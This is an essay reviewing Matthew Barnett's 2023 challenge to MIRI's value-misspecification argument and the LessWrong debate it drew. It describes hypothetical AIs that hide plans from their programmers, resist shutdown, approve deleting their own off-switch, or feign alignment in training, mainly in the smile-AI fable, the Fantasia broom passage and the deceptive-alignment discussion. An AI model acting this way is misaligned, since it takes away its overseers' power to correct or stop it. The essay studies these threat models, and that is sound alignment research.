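# Matthew Barnett's 2023 challenge to the historical value-misspecification argument

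## What MIRI wrote about specifying human values, 2007 to 2017

The historical value-misspecification argument is the claim that advanced AI would be dangerous partly because nobody knows how to write down what humans value accurately enough for a machine to pursue it safely. Its best-known proponents worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, under another name, to speed up the development of advanced AI, but it turned to the risks some years later. Nate Soares was its executive director by 2017, and Rob Bensinger worked on its communications. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting and risk, published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* on the forum LessWrong, after OpenAI's GPT-4 had led several people to reread what Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had written.

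### Basic concepts

Most of these writings treat an AI as an agent that tries to maximise a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. Yudkowsky gave the usual reason in a 2016 talk at Stanford, which MIRI published as *AI Alignment*. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose will keep paying for rides in a circle. He argued that an agent advanced enough to avoid such waste will behave as if it had consistent scores for outcomes, whatever its code looks like. Humans, he granted, do not behave this way, so a "human utility function" is an idealisation.

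Value specification, which MIRI also called value identification, means producing an explicit, usable function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. MIRI expected this to be hard mainly because of complexity of value, the thesis that what humans care about has no short description. Description length here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the thing described. Yudkowsky proposed that the function should ideally match people's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what they would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. CEV could differ a good deal from the judgements an ordinary person would give today.

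Researchers now often divide the problem into outer alignment, choosing a training objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment, getting the trained system to pursue that objective. The two terms came into use around 2019, so sorting the older MIRI texts under them involves some interpretation.

### Wishes, theses and genies

The earliest text in the dispute, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), centers on an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine and resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The user can also set the probability of a reset for each outcome. If heads has a 99% chance of triggering a reset and tails a 1% chance, a fair coin will come up tails with odds of 99 to 1.

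The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump can't take instructions in English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, away from the centre, which makes a reset unlikely. If the user forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

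The Outcome Pump's user wanted their mother alive but specified only her distance from the burning building. Specifying "alive" would not have been enough either, because it also matters whether the rescue leaves her badly burned or terrifies her. The wish would also have to cover how much the family dog's life counts, or a convicted murderer's. Yudkowsky argued that nobody can tell in advance which of these judgements will matter to how the Pump grants the wish, so the wish has to include them all. "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality," he wrote. He thought a description of that morality would be finite, because a brain is finite, but not small.

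By 2013 this had become one premise in a longer argument. In MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), Yudkowsky put complexity of value alongside four other theses:

- a sufficiently smart AI could improve itself very quickly (the intelligence explosion);
- great intelligence is compatible with almost any set of preferences (orthogonality);
- most goals give an agent reason to acquire matter and energy (convergent instrumental goals);
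- getting a goal system 90% right does not yield 90% of the value (fragility).

To illustrate fragility, he used the example of dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly. He also imagined aliens who share nearly all human values but are much harder to bore, and who might use most of their computing power to replay a single peak experience.

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructed the reasoning behind the claim that value is fragile. Two utility functions can agree closely over the ordinary cases people have in mind but may diverge in the far larger space that a powerful optimiser searches. The outcome that scores highest on the slightly wrong function may then score no better than a random outcome on the right one. Carlsmith did not consider the argument airtight, and noted Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather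 particular kinds of "slightly different". How much error a value function can tolerate depends on when and why the agreement fails, which the 2013 text does not settle.

Yudkowsky drew two lemmas. The first was that programmers should have an AI work out the right thing to do by modelling human decision-making and idealising it, rather than give it a list of good-sounding goals. He called this indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and CEV is an example of it. The second was that a friendly AI takes a lot of extra work. Some of that work goes into getting the goal system right and, "probably more importantly", some goes into making the rest of the AI keep the goal system unchanged through a billion rounds of self-modification.

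Bensinger's September 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" responds to the objection that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to understand what its makers meant, so they need only tell it to do that. Bensinger replied that programmers have to write the utility function of a "seed" AI, an early system, before it improves itself into a superintelligence. The superintelligence may understand human values better than any human does, but it acts on the function it started with, which the programmers wrote with their own imperfect understanding. In a passage that Barnett quotes, Bensinger added that even an instruction to become friendly once the AI is smart enough to know what "friendly" means "has to actually be coded in to the AI", at a stage when nothing inside the machine yet understands the words.

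### Learning values from examples

If nobody can write the function by hand, a machine might be able to learn it. Soares (2015) discussed this idea in *The Value Learning Problem*, beginning with why handwritten goals fail. One proposal he criticised came from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who suggested training a system to recognise happy faces and voices, then building an AI to maximise the happiness that system recognises. Soares asked the reader to picture outcomes as points in a space with three axes: the number of happy-looking human-shaped objects, their size, and their moral importance. Nearly all human experience falls in one small region of this space, where the objects are people about two metres tall. Hibbard's goal refers only to the number of objects, so a strong optimiser would maximise that number regardless of size or moral importance, producing vast numbers of tiny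 puppets that imitate joy. If puppets were forbidden, it would turn to the closest alternative still allowed.

Learning looked more hopeful to him because of cats. Nobody can write down a good rule for spotting a cat in a video, yet people can train a system that spots them. He saw several obstacles to doing the same for values:

- The system might expect further training to lower the scores of outcomes it currently rates highly, and so remove its own learning mechanism. Designing an AI that accepts correction and shutdown by its operators is the problem of corrigibility.
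- Its picture of the world might change. A system trained to make diamond, defined by carbon atoms, might switch to a physics of protons and neutrons and no longer find any "carbon atoms" to count.
- It might learn the wrong lesson. Soares retold a machine-learning parable about a classifier that seemed to detect tanks hidden in woods. The photographs with tanks came from a cloudy day and the others from a sunny one, and the classifier had learned brightness.

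Later in the paper, he wrote that a system with a detailed model of people "may already have the data needed" to tell what they care about, and that the difficulty would be getting it to use that data correctly. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presented the paper as the last of six describing its research agenda. The following year, a workshop at a major AI conference accepted a revised version, in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

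MIRI's technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein), made value specification one of three research areas. It spent about two pages on the topic and about five on the design of highly reliable agents, which covers topics such as decision theory and an agent's reasoning about its own successors. Value specification was more prominent in MIRI's machine-learning agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), which listed specifying the right kind of objective function as one of two major obstacles. The other was designing systems that avoid harm even when the objective does not quite fit what the designer intended.

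The Stanford talk contains a fable that illustrates both obstacles. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles, and while it is weak it can do so only by making people happy. A smarter version proposes giving people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for administering drugs. An even smarter version thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates. It also predicts that the programmers would edit its utility function if they knew of this plan, so it behaves reassuringly until they cannot stop it. In Yudkowsky's telling, the AI by then understands what its makers want quite well, at least in a crude way.

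### The broom and the cauldron

In his Google talk *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) used a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. In MIRI's transcript, Mickey's program starts with a scoring function that gives 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program predicts the expected score of each available action, then picks one with a high expected score. Soares called this last step "sorta-argmax" because a real machine doesn't have time to check every action.

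With scores of 1 and 0, the expected score of an action is the probability that the cauldron ends up full. Suppose the broom has filled the cauldron and puts that probability at 99.9%. The cauldron might still have a slow leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, and another bucket of water would help in some of those cases.

| Action | Chance cauldron is full | Chance of flood | Broom's expected score | Expected score with −10 for a flood |
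|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.9990 | 0 | 0.9990 | 0.9990 |
| Pour one more bucket | 0.9995 | 0.05 | 0.9995 | 0.4995 |
| Pour all night | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.9999 | −9.0001 |

The 99.9% and the −10 come from Soares; the other figures are illustrative. Under the broom's scoring function, adding one more bucket scores 0.0005 higher than stopping, and pouring all night scores higher still. These gains are tiny, but nothing offsets them, because the function has no term for floods.

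The last column adds one such term, −10 if the workshop floods. Soares's fuller version of what Mickey cares about also includes +0.2 if the result is funny, −1,000,000 if someone dies, "and a whole lot more". With only the flood term added, a bucket that raises the chance of success by 0.0005 is worth pouring only if the risk of a flood is below 0.00005, or one in 20,000, so the broom stops at a 5% risk.

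That repairs the omission but leaves Soares's second difficulty, that the broom is maximising a probability that never quite reaches 1. A broom that avoids floods would still have reason to spend spare resources on the last 0.1%, perhaps by building another broom to guard the cauldron. It would also have reason to resist shutdown, since it cannot top up the cauldron while suspended. Soares tried adding a suspend button with a separate score for stopping when someone presses it, but this gives the broom a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. A correction term can make a press and no press equally attractive. The broom then acts as though the chance of a press were zero, and will approve a software update that deletes the button.

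Soares thought most of the critical work was in designing a process that learns the values and making sure the search is "correctly hooked up" to the resulting function. His reply to people who expected plain-language instructions to be enough was that a system's model of the world may contain a lot about human language and concepts without any of it changing the system's objective.

A page on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky published much of his thinking on alignment, criticises another proposed route to safe shutdown. In this proposal, the AI is unsure what its true utility function is and treats human behaviour as evidence about it. If its operators try to switch it off, it should infer that it has made a mistake and let them. The page's objection, called "fully updated deference", is that such an AI can do better by watching people until it has learned all it can. After that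 it has no reason to defer, and if it foresees this, it has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

Scott Alexander, in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), described the page as MIRI's reply to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. He summarised it with a joke about an AI, supposedly built to optimise human preferences, that plans to tile the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is willing to learn only about the colour.

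The same page contains MIRI's most precise account of value identification, which Barnett quotes. The ideal is a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. A superintelligence would be good at working out the physical facts, so having such a function "probably solves the whole problem". A rule for learning the function from evidence might be much simpler than the function itself. According to the page, every formal proposal for such a rule had quickly failed as of 2017.

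### Knowing, stating and wanting

These texts concern at least three separate tasks. The first is getting an AI to know human values, meaning it can predict what people would approve of. The second is writing those values in a usable form, as a function that people can query and connect to a machine. The third is giving an AI those values as its goal, so that it uses them to choose its actions.

Any of these can be missing while another is present. A broom whose world-model correctly predicts Mickey's dismay will still flood the workshop if its score leaves out floods. As Barnett observes, an AI that knows what people value could lie or stay silent, so they may not get a usable statement of it. The Outcome Pump brings about exactly what its user entered, so any failure comes entirely from the user's statement. Soares's example from evolution involves a different failure. Natural selection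 strictly applied a single, simple criterion, genetic fitness, yet it produced people who can understand that criterion and use birth control anyway.

MIRI did not always separate these tasks. In the part of the technical agenda that Barnett quotes, Soares and Fallenstein write that a system able to figure out the intended goals must also be deliberately built to pursue them. In the next paragraph they call it "implausible if not impossible" to write those intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks, and conclude that an agent must learn its operators' preferences and act on them. They call all of this "the value learning problem".

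## Barnett's argument and the dispute over what MIRI had claimed

Barnett first made his case in a LessWrong comment in April 2023, about a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, and expanded it that October into *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Both versions begin with an existing dispute. MIRI's critics pointed out that GPT-4 had common sense, which they thought Yudkowsky's story about the burning building had predicted AI would lack. In Barnett's summary, which he admitted was a caricature, MIRI replied that understanding human values had never been the problem and that the difficulty was making an AI care about them. Barnett thought this exchange skipped over value specification.

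### The argument

1. MIRI's writers said it would be hard to specify an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. The main reason they gave was that human values are complex.
2. GPT-4 can tell people which outcomes are good and which are bad, in text they can read, at close to an average person's level.
3. GPT-4 generally does what users intend, even where their literal words would allow something else.
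4. Therefore value specification is easier than MIRI made it look, and its writers should expect alignment to be somewhat easier than they used to.

Barnett expected the usable function to come from successors to GPT-4 that handle other media as well as text. Engineers could ask such a model whether an outcome is good and treat its answer as the value function. The model would state its judgement openly, which matters to the argument. In response to Barnett's April comment, someone objected that an AI's grasp of human values might amount to 4,000 unlabelled nodes in a world-model of a trillion, which would be no help to anyone who couldn't find them. Barnett replied that nobody has to search inside GPT-4, because they can ask it for ethical advice in English.

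Barnett said he did not think MIRI had expected AIs to lack an understanding of human values, and he called that reading a strawman. He also said he was not claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values, that value specification is completely solved, or that the rest of alignment is easy.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Barnett had misunderstood GPT-4 but granted that its common sense was at least slightly good news, since people would have taken a lack of common sense as bad news. How good the news is depends partly on what MIRI had expected. Much of the thread was about MIRI's old texts, although Barnett himself wrote that MIRI's current arguments mattered far more than any mistakes it made ten years earlier. One commenter disagreed, arguing that people who have been wrong repeatedly in the same direction deserve less attention now.

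### Did MIRI say specification was hard?

After Barnett clarified his claim, Bensinger replied that MIRI had never considered such a function an important part of the alignment problem. Barnett answered with the Arbital passage on the ideal value function, presumably written by Yudkowsky, which includes the remark that having the function "probably solves the whole problem". The passage is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's reply, but it is weaker evidence for Barnett's exact premise, because its function returns humanity's true values, while Barnett's returns roughly what an ordinary person would say.

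In 2024 Barnett quoted a more direct Arbital passage, on complexity of value. According to the passage, an AI with a simple, harmful goal is possible, but building a nice one might not be difficult if the right goal were barely harder to encode than "make diamonds". Complexity of value is the further claim that it will be difficult, "because niceness requires a lot of work to specify". This comes close to stating Barnett's first premise outright.

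Bensinger also questioned the term "value identification", which Barnett had defined as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent". The definition came from an Arbital page that Bensinger described as a three-sentence stub. Bensinger said he couldn't tell whether the pinpointing was supposed to happen in the agent's beliefs or in its goals, and he found no results when he searched MIRI's website for the term. The empty search means little, since MIRI's technical agenda has a whole section on the subject, which it calls "value specification". The ambiguity matters more, because if an outcome counts as pinpointed only once the agent is aiming at it, GPT-4's answers to ethical questions leave most of the problem unsolved. Barnett said he had relied on the stub because he couldn't find a clean definition anywhere else.

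Barnett and Soares disagreed over a talk and a paper by Soares. In the 2017 talk, Soares drew one arrow for the process that learns the objective and another for connecting that objective to the search over actions. Barnett took this to mean that MIRI was worried about both steps. Soares replied by pointing to the abstract of his value-learning paper, where he had written that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. He said he had always used "value learning" for the problem of getting an AI to act towards what is valuable, and that he hadn't chosen the name.

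The abstract is good evidence against the view that Soares expected AIs to misunderstand people, but Barnett didn't hold that view. He had quoted a different sentence, from the 2016 version, which calls extracting preferences safely "no easy task". Soares could consistently have believed both that AIs would understand people and that extracting preferences safely would be difficult.

Soares tried several restatements of Barnett's argument, and Barnett said one of them was closest to what he was arguing. In that version, Soares had once expected that getting sensible answers to everyday moral questions would take a lot of work, but it took very little. Values must therefore be easier to extract from human data than he had thought, more like "diamond" and less like random noise. But Soares added that choosing something worth optimising for made up less than 20% of the alignment problem as he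 saw it. One participant in the April discussion recalled that Yudkowsky had also called value identification the easy part, with getting an AI to care perhaps ten times harder. The participant could not readily find the source.

So part of the disagreement is over how hard MIRI must have thought specification was for Barnett's argument to work. His premise requires that MIRI thought it was difficult and worth solving, and the texts support that. Those who replied mostly argue that it was never the main difficulty, which can also be true. If Soares's 20% is right, though, even a complete solution would justify only a modest change of mind about alignment as a whole.

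### The cauldron again

A commenter called dsj thought the clearest evidence was the example of the broom and the cauldron. dsj recalled that MIRI's people had repeatedly said nobody knew how to get a general-purpose AI to do a simple, bounded, everyday task without it wanting to take over the world, and that nobody said at the time that the cauldron stood for something more exotic. dsj regarded GPT-4 as roughly such an AI and thought that many people should have changed their minds when it did everyday tasks and then stopped.

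Bensinger had worked with Yudkowsky and Soares on the main write-ups that used the example, and he said this was "definitely not what we were thinking". He described the cauldron as a toy problem about a gap in theory: nobody could write down a simple formal description of an optimiser that reliably fills a bucket without serious side effects, even though the task sounds trivial. MIRI hoped this would annoy someone enough to work out the missing mathematics, and it used a children's cartoon to make it obvious that the problem was not a robotics challenge. Bensinger also pointed to the qualifications in Soares's talk, which limit the worry to systems that are very good at modelling their environment or clever enough to see that shutdown would lower their score. He suspected MIRI would have used the same example even if neural networks had already been filling buckets in 2016.

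In dsj's view, this missed the point. The qualifications showed that MIRI pictured a general AI as maximising an expected score, and dsj thought GPT-4 had undermined that picture. GPT-4 is smart enough to know what being shut down would mean, dsj argued, but limited enough that if it really wanted to prevent shutdown, people would already have seen some incompetent takeover attempts.

The talk offers some support to both Barnett and Bensinger. Mickey's scoring function leaves out terms, which is a failure of specification, and GPT-4 can supply many of them if someone asks what else matters when filling a cauldron. Bensinger's account fits the talk's other difficulty, that the broom keeps working to raise the probability that the cauldron is full by another fraction of a percent. GPT-4 offers no formal solution to that problem because it wasn't built to search for the action with the highest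 score.

Elsewhere in the thread, Bensinger conceded that MIRI should have been more explicit about inner alignment. MIRI's introduction to corrigibility had left the subject out because the problem could be illustrated without it. It is somewhat understandable, then, if readers thought MIRI was mainly worried about badly written objectives.

### Understanding a sentence in English

In a footnote to *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett suggested that MIRI's researchers had been pessimistic because they expected AI to understand language only just before it reached human-level general intelligence, too late for that understanding to help with alignment. His evidence included a 2010 exchange in which someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied "Well said" and promised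 to try to remember the line.

In the comments, a user called gallabytes went further, writing that everyone agreed Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to understand people, and that the dispute was about what machines would understand before that point. According to gallabytes, Yudkowsky had considered their expected lack of understanding a major part of the problem. Barnett thought the 2010 exchange gave this claim "some support". Bensinger, exasperated, objected that a forecast of when machines will master language is not an opinion about how much of alignment that mastery would solve.

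The rest of the 2010 comment supports Bensinger's reading. Its author compared AI to chess, where programs went from playing legal moves to beating grandmasters in a few decades, and doubted that going from understanding English to controlling the Earth would take as long. Yudkowsky was agreeing with a claim about the speed of progress. Another commenter, Chris van Merwijk, noted that on this reading the prediction could still come true.

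Other evidence better supports Barnett's point about timing. Bensinger's 2013 essay assumes that programmers must code the goal before the machine can understand it. GPT-4 had that understanding while it was still weak enough for people to study and use. Bensinger acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted language ability at the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and that this had changed some of their models of AI, but he denied that it solved a major part of alignment.

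Lauro Langosco, another participant, searched the sources Barnett cites for a statement by MIRI that it would be hard to build an AI that understands human values as well as GPT-4 does and is as willing to answer honestly. Langosco found no such statement there or anywhere else. Barnett answered that MIRI didn't need to have made that exact claim, because it had said value specification would be hard.

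Langosco's test is strict, since nobody at MIRI was describing chatbots in 2016. But it does show that the old texts can't establish a step in Barnett's reasoning, that a language model's answers count as the function MIRI was asking for. Barnett seems to have recognised this. He offered Langosco three possible objections: his definition differed from MIRI's; GPT-4 was not even a partial solution to the problem MIRI meant; or it was close to a solution, but solving that problem doesn't address the hard parts of outer alignment. He was most sympathetic to the third and least to the first.

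### Answers to a different claim

Yudkowsky began his reply by denying that he had ever, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a human would approve of. He wrote that anyone who had reached that interpretation by reading his work closely had "arrived at a contradiction" and should start over. Barnett responded by quoting his own paragraph rejecting that view. His best guess was that Yudkowsky was responding to a composite of all the people who had made worse arguments to him over the years, and he said he had some sympathy. Barnett later posted an addendum saying that all three MIRI authors had misinterpreted him in this way, that readers had heavily upvoted their replies anyway, and that he was now pessimistic about having a nuanced conversation on LessWrong.

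A commenter called TekhneMakre agreed that Yudkowsky had probably not read the post carefully, and pointed to the paragraph that separates an AI that merely understands values from a function people can query. Barnett then admitted that he had added that paragraph after publication. He said the version the MIRI authors answered made essentially the same point in another passage, which says that GPT-4 reports its judgements "visibly to us, in a legible way". The April comment also contrasts a model that says "out loud" which outcomes are valuable with one that only knows. The edit therefore made an existing idea easier to find, and it doesn't look like a retreat to a safer position.

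Langosco was less willing to blame the readers. The claim Barnett disowned is similar to the one he made, and Langosco had confused the two on a first reading. The same confusion came up in an exchange with dsj. Langosco had summarised Barnett as saying that MIRI thought AI "wouldn't understand human values and also not lie to us", which sounded to dsj like the strawman. Langosco explained that the sentence needed brackets, because it meant that MIRI had supposedly doubted AI would both understand human values and be honest about them.

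The summary that worked best came from a commenter called Linch. In 2000 or 2010, Linch wrote, people should have been very unsure how complex human values are. At one extreme, capturing them might require simulating many people in endless moral discussion, where one small error ruins everything. At the other, a short mathematical statement might do. Now suppose someone in 2000 had learned that a 100-line Python program could specify human values perfectly. They should have concluded that values aren't all that complex, and that alignment would be easier than they feared, though they would still have to get an AI to optimise for what the program says. Linch thought the world of 2023 had something like that program, with some relaxations:

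- it sits in part of GPT-4's weights and takes far more than 100 lines;
- it must be much simpler than GPT-4 as a whole, since GPT-4 knows about so much else;
- it is imperfect, with about the moral understanding of a person at the 85th percentile.

Barnett accepted this but said he was making no claim about fragility. An AI with every human value except an objection to murder could still be catastrophic. He later qualified his agreement, saying he cared most about having an explicit, easily obtained representation of values that developers could use to give accurate feedback in training, whether or not the underlying values were simple. That makes his argument depend less on Kolmogorov complexity and much more on how well such feedback works.

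### The dispute in 2024

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, complaining that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he had expected superintelligences to struggle to predict human values. He pointed out that the essay's central example isn't an AI. Its subject is the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters to a larger argument because it determines how complex a goal people have to instill in an AI.

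Barnett replied beneath the essay that October, unsure whether the note was aimed at him. He couldn't see why Yudkowsky would bring up the complexity of human values if it has no bearing on how hard it is to make an AI care about them. If it does have a bearing, he argued, then a reliable function that scores states of the world ought to help, because the AI would only have to care about that one function, which is simple to refer to. Yudkowsky answered that even a perfect function of this kind would not change the complexity of what has to go inside the AI. It might simplify some approaches to alignment, he said, but those would still be too hard because nobody knows how to point an AI at anything.

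Another participant described two ways complexity might enter the larger argument. In the first, training gives an AI its values through a process developers can't steer, and complicated values are unlikely to arise by chance. In the second, complicated values are harder to point at, so aligning an AI with them takes more work. A function that people can query addresses only the second version.

Someone else noticed that the version about chance hardly needs complexity, which weakens this apparent vindication of Yudkowsky. If a goal takes N bits to write down, a random string of that length matches it with probability 1 in 2^N. At just 50 bits, that is less than one in a quadrillion. An unsteered process would therefore miss almost any goal chosen in advance, including fairly simple ones. Complexity matters much more in the version about pointing, which is also the more natural reading of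 Arbital's line about niceness taking a lot of work to specify.

The exchange ended in a disagreement over Barnett's description of the essay as portraying an outer alignment problem. Yudkowsky called this ahistorical because other people invented the distinction between outer and inner alignment years later. He also doesn't think the distinction divides the problem cleanly. Barnett said he was using the term only as a description, and that Yudkowsky kept missing his point. One onlooker suspected that Yudkowsky had seen so many bad arguments on the subject that he had become too quick to assume new ones repeated them.

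In LessWrong's annual review, where users reassess older posts, Seth Herd called Barnett's post "extremely important but not well executed". He thought it raised perhaps the most important open question in the field, why some alignment thinkers expect the problem to be very hard and others fairly easy, but that the discussion had made essentially no progress on it. Barnett agreed about the execution. He stood by the substance but thought he should have written more carefully and should not have adopted MIRI's framing. His restatement drops most of the textual detail. He wrote that around 2015 many people concerned with AI safety expected an AI to carry out whatever goal it received too literally, and that current models don't treat their instructions that way.

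Martin Randall's review also defended the history. He wrote that "we", meaning more people than MIRI, had changed their minds between 2007 and 2023. In 2007 they thought it was impossible to extract approximate human values safely into a convenient form, because it would take a superintelligence, and an unaligned one would kill everybody first. Randall wrote that language models had since shown that a much weaker system could do it. He thought GPT-3 had already been important evidence for this, and that many of the first replies had attacked Barnett for claims he didn't make. But he did not find the change very reassuring. Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI has 43 entries, and Randall thought Barnett had dealt with only part of one and that the rest were still more than enough to kill everyone.

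## Why knowing human values may not help an AI to want them

In part of his reply to *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky distinguishes what an AI predicts from what it prefers, meaning what it tries to bring about. This part of the reply doesn't depend on what MIRI wrote in earlier years. Yudkowsky thinks that getting a machine to predict well is straightforward in theory, even if it takes a lot of work in practice, but that shaping its preferences is hard even in theory.

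### Prediction and preference

His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Human wishes have a lot of hidden complexity.
2. An AI that grants them safely needs all of that complexity in its preferences.
3. Getting anything at all into an AI's preferences is a shaky business, and it is shakier for something complicated than for a single bit of information.
4. An AI can have the same complexity in its predictive model without any of it reaching its preferences.

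Yudkowsky thought his critics had replaced his longer argument with a one-step argument that wishes are complex, so an AI will struggle to predict them. GPT-4's sensible answers would refute the one-step argument, but they aren't evidence against the longer one.

Yudkowsky granted that prediction helps a little, since an AI has to represent a thing somewhere before it can want it. He compared this to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The bearings might belong in the machine if anyone could build it, but better bearings shouldn't make anyone more hopeful of building it. The comparison assumes a lot, because perpetual motion is impossible and Yudkowsky claims only that shaping an AI's preferences is hard. If shaping them is hard but possible, better prediction could help a lot, provided someone finds a way to use it.

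Yudkowsky apparently also replied to gallabytes. He conceded that if language models end up at the centre of advanced AI, sentences in human language might play an essential part in its thinking, which would be a small piece of good news. The much larger bad news, he said, was that AI had arrived through deep learning, which is very opaque. He also rejected the idea of putting a model's picture of human moral talk in charge of a superintelligence. He said developers should want to instil things like corrigibility and low impact, which aren't in the training data because humans don't have those values. Someone answered that people do write about those ideas, so a model can learn them and developers can use them to define a goal. That seems right, but a model that understands corrigibility still may not want to be corrigible, just as one that understands kindness may not want to be kind.

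### The counting argument

One commenter summarized the dispute with caricatures of both views. In the caricature of Yudkowsky's view, human values are such a small target that an AI won't come to care about them by chance. Barnett's view becomes the claim that a very short message can now identify roughly human values, because code can call GPT and ask it what is good.

Suppose, for illustration, that a full description of human values takes 1,000 bits and the instruction "ask GPT what is good" takes 20. A random string would match the description once in 2^1000 tries and the instruction about once in a million. The instruction is so short only because GPT-4 holds the rest of the information, but the comparison is still fair if the AI can consult GPT-4.

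Nobody proposes to choose an AI's goals at random, so the bits are more useful as a measure of how much control developers need. If developers could reliably fix 20 bits of an AI's goal, they would hit the short target every time but the long one only once in 2^980 tries. On these numbers, Barnett's pointer would help enormously if developers had a little control over what an AI wants, but Yudkowsky thinks they don't have even that much.

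Another commenter objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" also takes very few bits to specify, as does phoning a local moral philosopher or the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Presumably none of these calls solves part of the alignment problem, so anyone who thinks GPT-4 helps solve it should explain how to use it.

One person thought the phone call fails mainly because the person called is less intelligent than the superintelligence asking. Another pointed out that the person called would lack the context for each decision, couldn't absorb it all, and would be far too slow to consult every time. A language model inside the AI would share the AI's knowledge and train of thought, so the AI could consult it at every step. A user called Writer suggested using the model during training, where it could give feedback much faster than a person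 and for much longer.

An adviser available at every step is better than a stranger on the phone, but the AI still has to care about the advice. Writer's suggestion is harder to dismiss, because the model's evaluations change the AI during training whether or not the AI cares about them.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had a different objection to counting bits this way. He would measure how complex a goal is given everything the AI already knows, then compare it with rival goals. Training tends to produce the simplest system that fits the data, so it will tend to favor human values only if they are simpler than the alternatives. A better model of the world makes human values easier to specify, but it does the same for everything else.

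Suppose, again with invented numbers, that human values take 1,000 bits to describe, some rival goal takes 990, and each extra bit halves the odds that training finds a goal. The rival is then 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely. A better world-model might cut the two descriptions to 20 bits and 10 bits, but the rival would still be 1,024 times as likely because it would still be 10 bits shorter. A joke elsewhere in the thread illustrates the same worry by suggesting that the short instruction might turn out to be "call GPT and ask it what Sam Altman thinks is good".

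Rival goals matter only if they fit the training data too. Hubinger thinks a great many would, because of deceptive alignment, in which an AI with some other long-term goal behaves well during training so that it can pursue that goal later. Almost any long-term goal gives it a reason to do this, so the combined probability of all these goals could far exceed that of the aligned ones. He saw some hope in language models because pure prediction may be a simple goal compared with human values, and perhaps simple enough to beat the deceptive goals, though he thought that could go either way. His argument shows that a shorter description of human values isn't enough by itself, but not which goals training actually favours, and nobody in the thread had measurements of that.

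### Whether reality "bites back"

One participant asked why it should be so much harder to get an AI to adopt human values than to get it to identify them when asked. Bensinger answered that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. A reasoning flaw that keeps an AI from understanding human psychology will probably also make it worse at astrophysics and economics, so training on many different tasks will tend to correct the flaw. But an AI that doesn't value human welfare may be just as good at astrophysics.

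This also explains why Bensinger thinks complexity matters for preferences even though AIs learn complex facts easily. Developers who want an AI to know the state of the world economy can give it good habits of reasoning and some basic knowledge, then let it work out the rest, but no such shortcut will make it value one particular state of the economy.

A user called 1a3orn replied that this depends entirely on how developers train the AI. If half the training examples and half the tests reward it for acting well, then the AI loses as much reward for wrong preferences as for false beliefs.

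Bensinger accepted that training can apply some pressure. To show why he thought it was the wrong kind, he imagined developers who want a smarter-than-human AI that plays Atari games well and has the goal of maximising the amount of diamond in the universe:

- The AI might really want to calculate digits of pi, and believe that making diamond is currently the best way to get what it wants. It would behave just like the intended AI, so nothing would select against it.
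- Whatever makes it better at one Atari game will tend to make it better at others, but won't make it care more about diamond.
- If it has learned to like carbon atoms, it is under no extra pressure to learn the rest of the goal. An AI with half of the useful capabilities, by contrast, will tend to want the others.

He added that developers can't give an AI a thumbs-down for destroying the world, because they would be dead.

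1a3orn was unconvinced, especially about the carbon atoms. If an AI has learned not to lie but hasn't learned that it's fine to lie to Nazis, it will get a bad score when that case comes up. As its mistakes become subtler, the feedback becomes more detailed. 1a3orn argued that developers control every adjustment that training makes, and that an AI won't acquire a kind of coherence that training never rewards.

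1a3orn has the better argument about half-learned values, at least where developers can recognise the missing half and write examples of it. The AI that secretly wants digits of pi is a bigger problem, because more detailed feedback still covers only what the AI does. But that example assumes an AI that already has a long-term goal of its own and plans around its training. 1a3orn's remark about coherence is a good reason to doubt that GPT-4 was like that, but a weaker reason to doubt it of systems that developers train to carry out long plans.

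### What GPT-4 prefers

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, questioned the apparent assumption behind Yudkowsky's whole reply, that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. He asked how anyone could tell, and what knowledge of a model's internal structure supported the claim. Training a model to predict text doesn't mean that it is "just predicting" and never chooses an answer or wants to finish a task. If models do make decisions in that sense, success at making them less sycophantic is real evidence that developers can control their motives.

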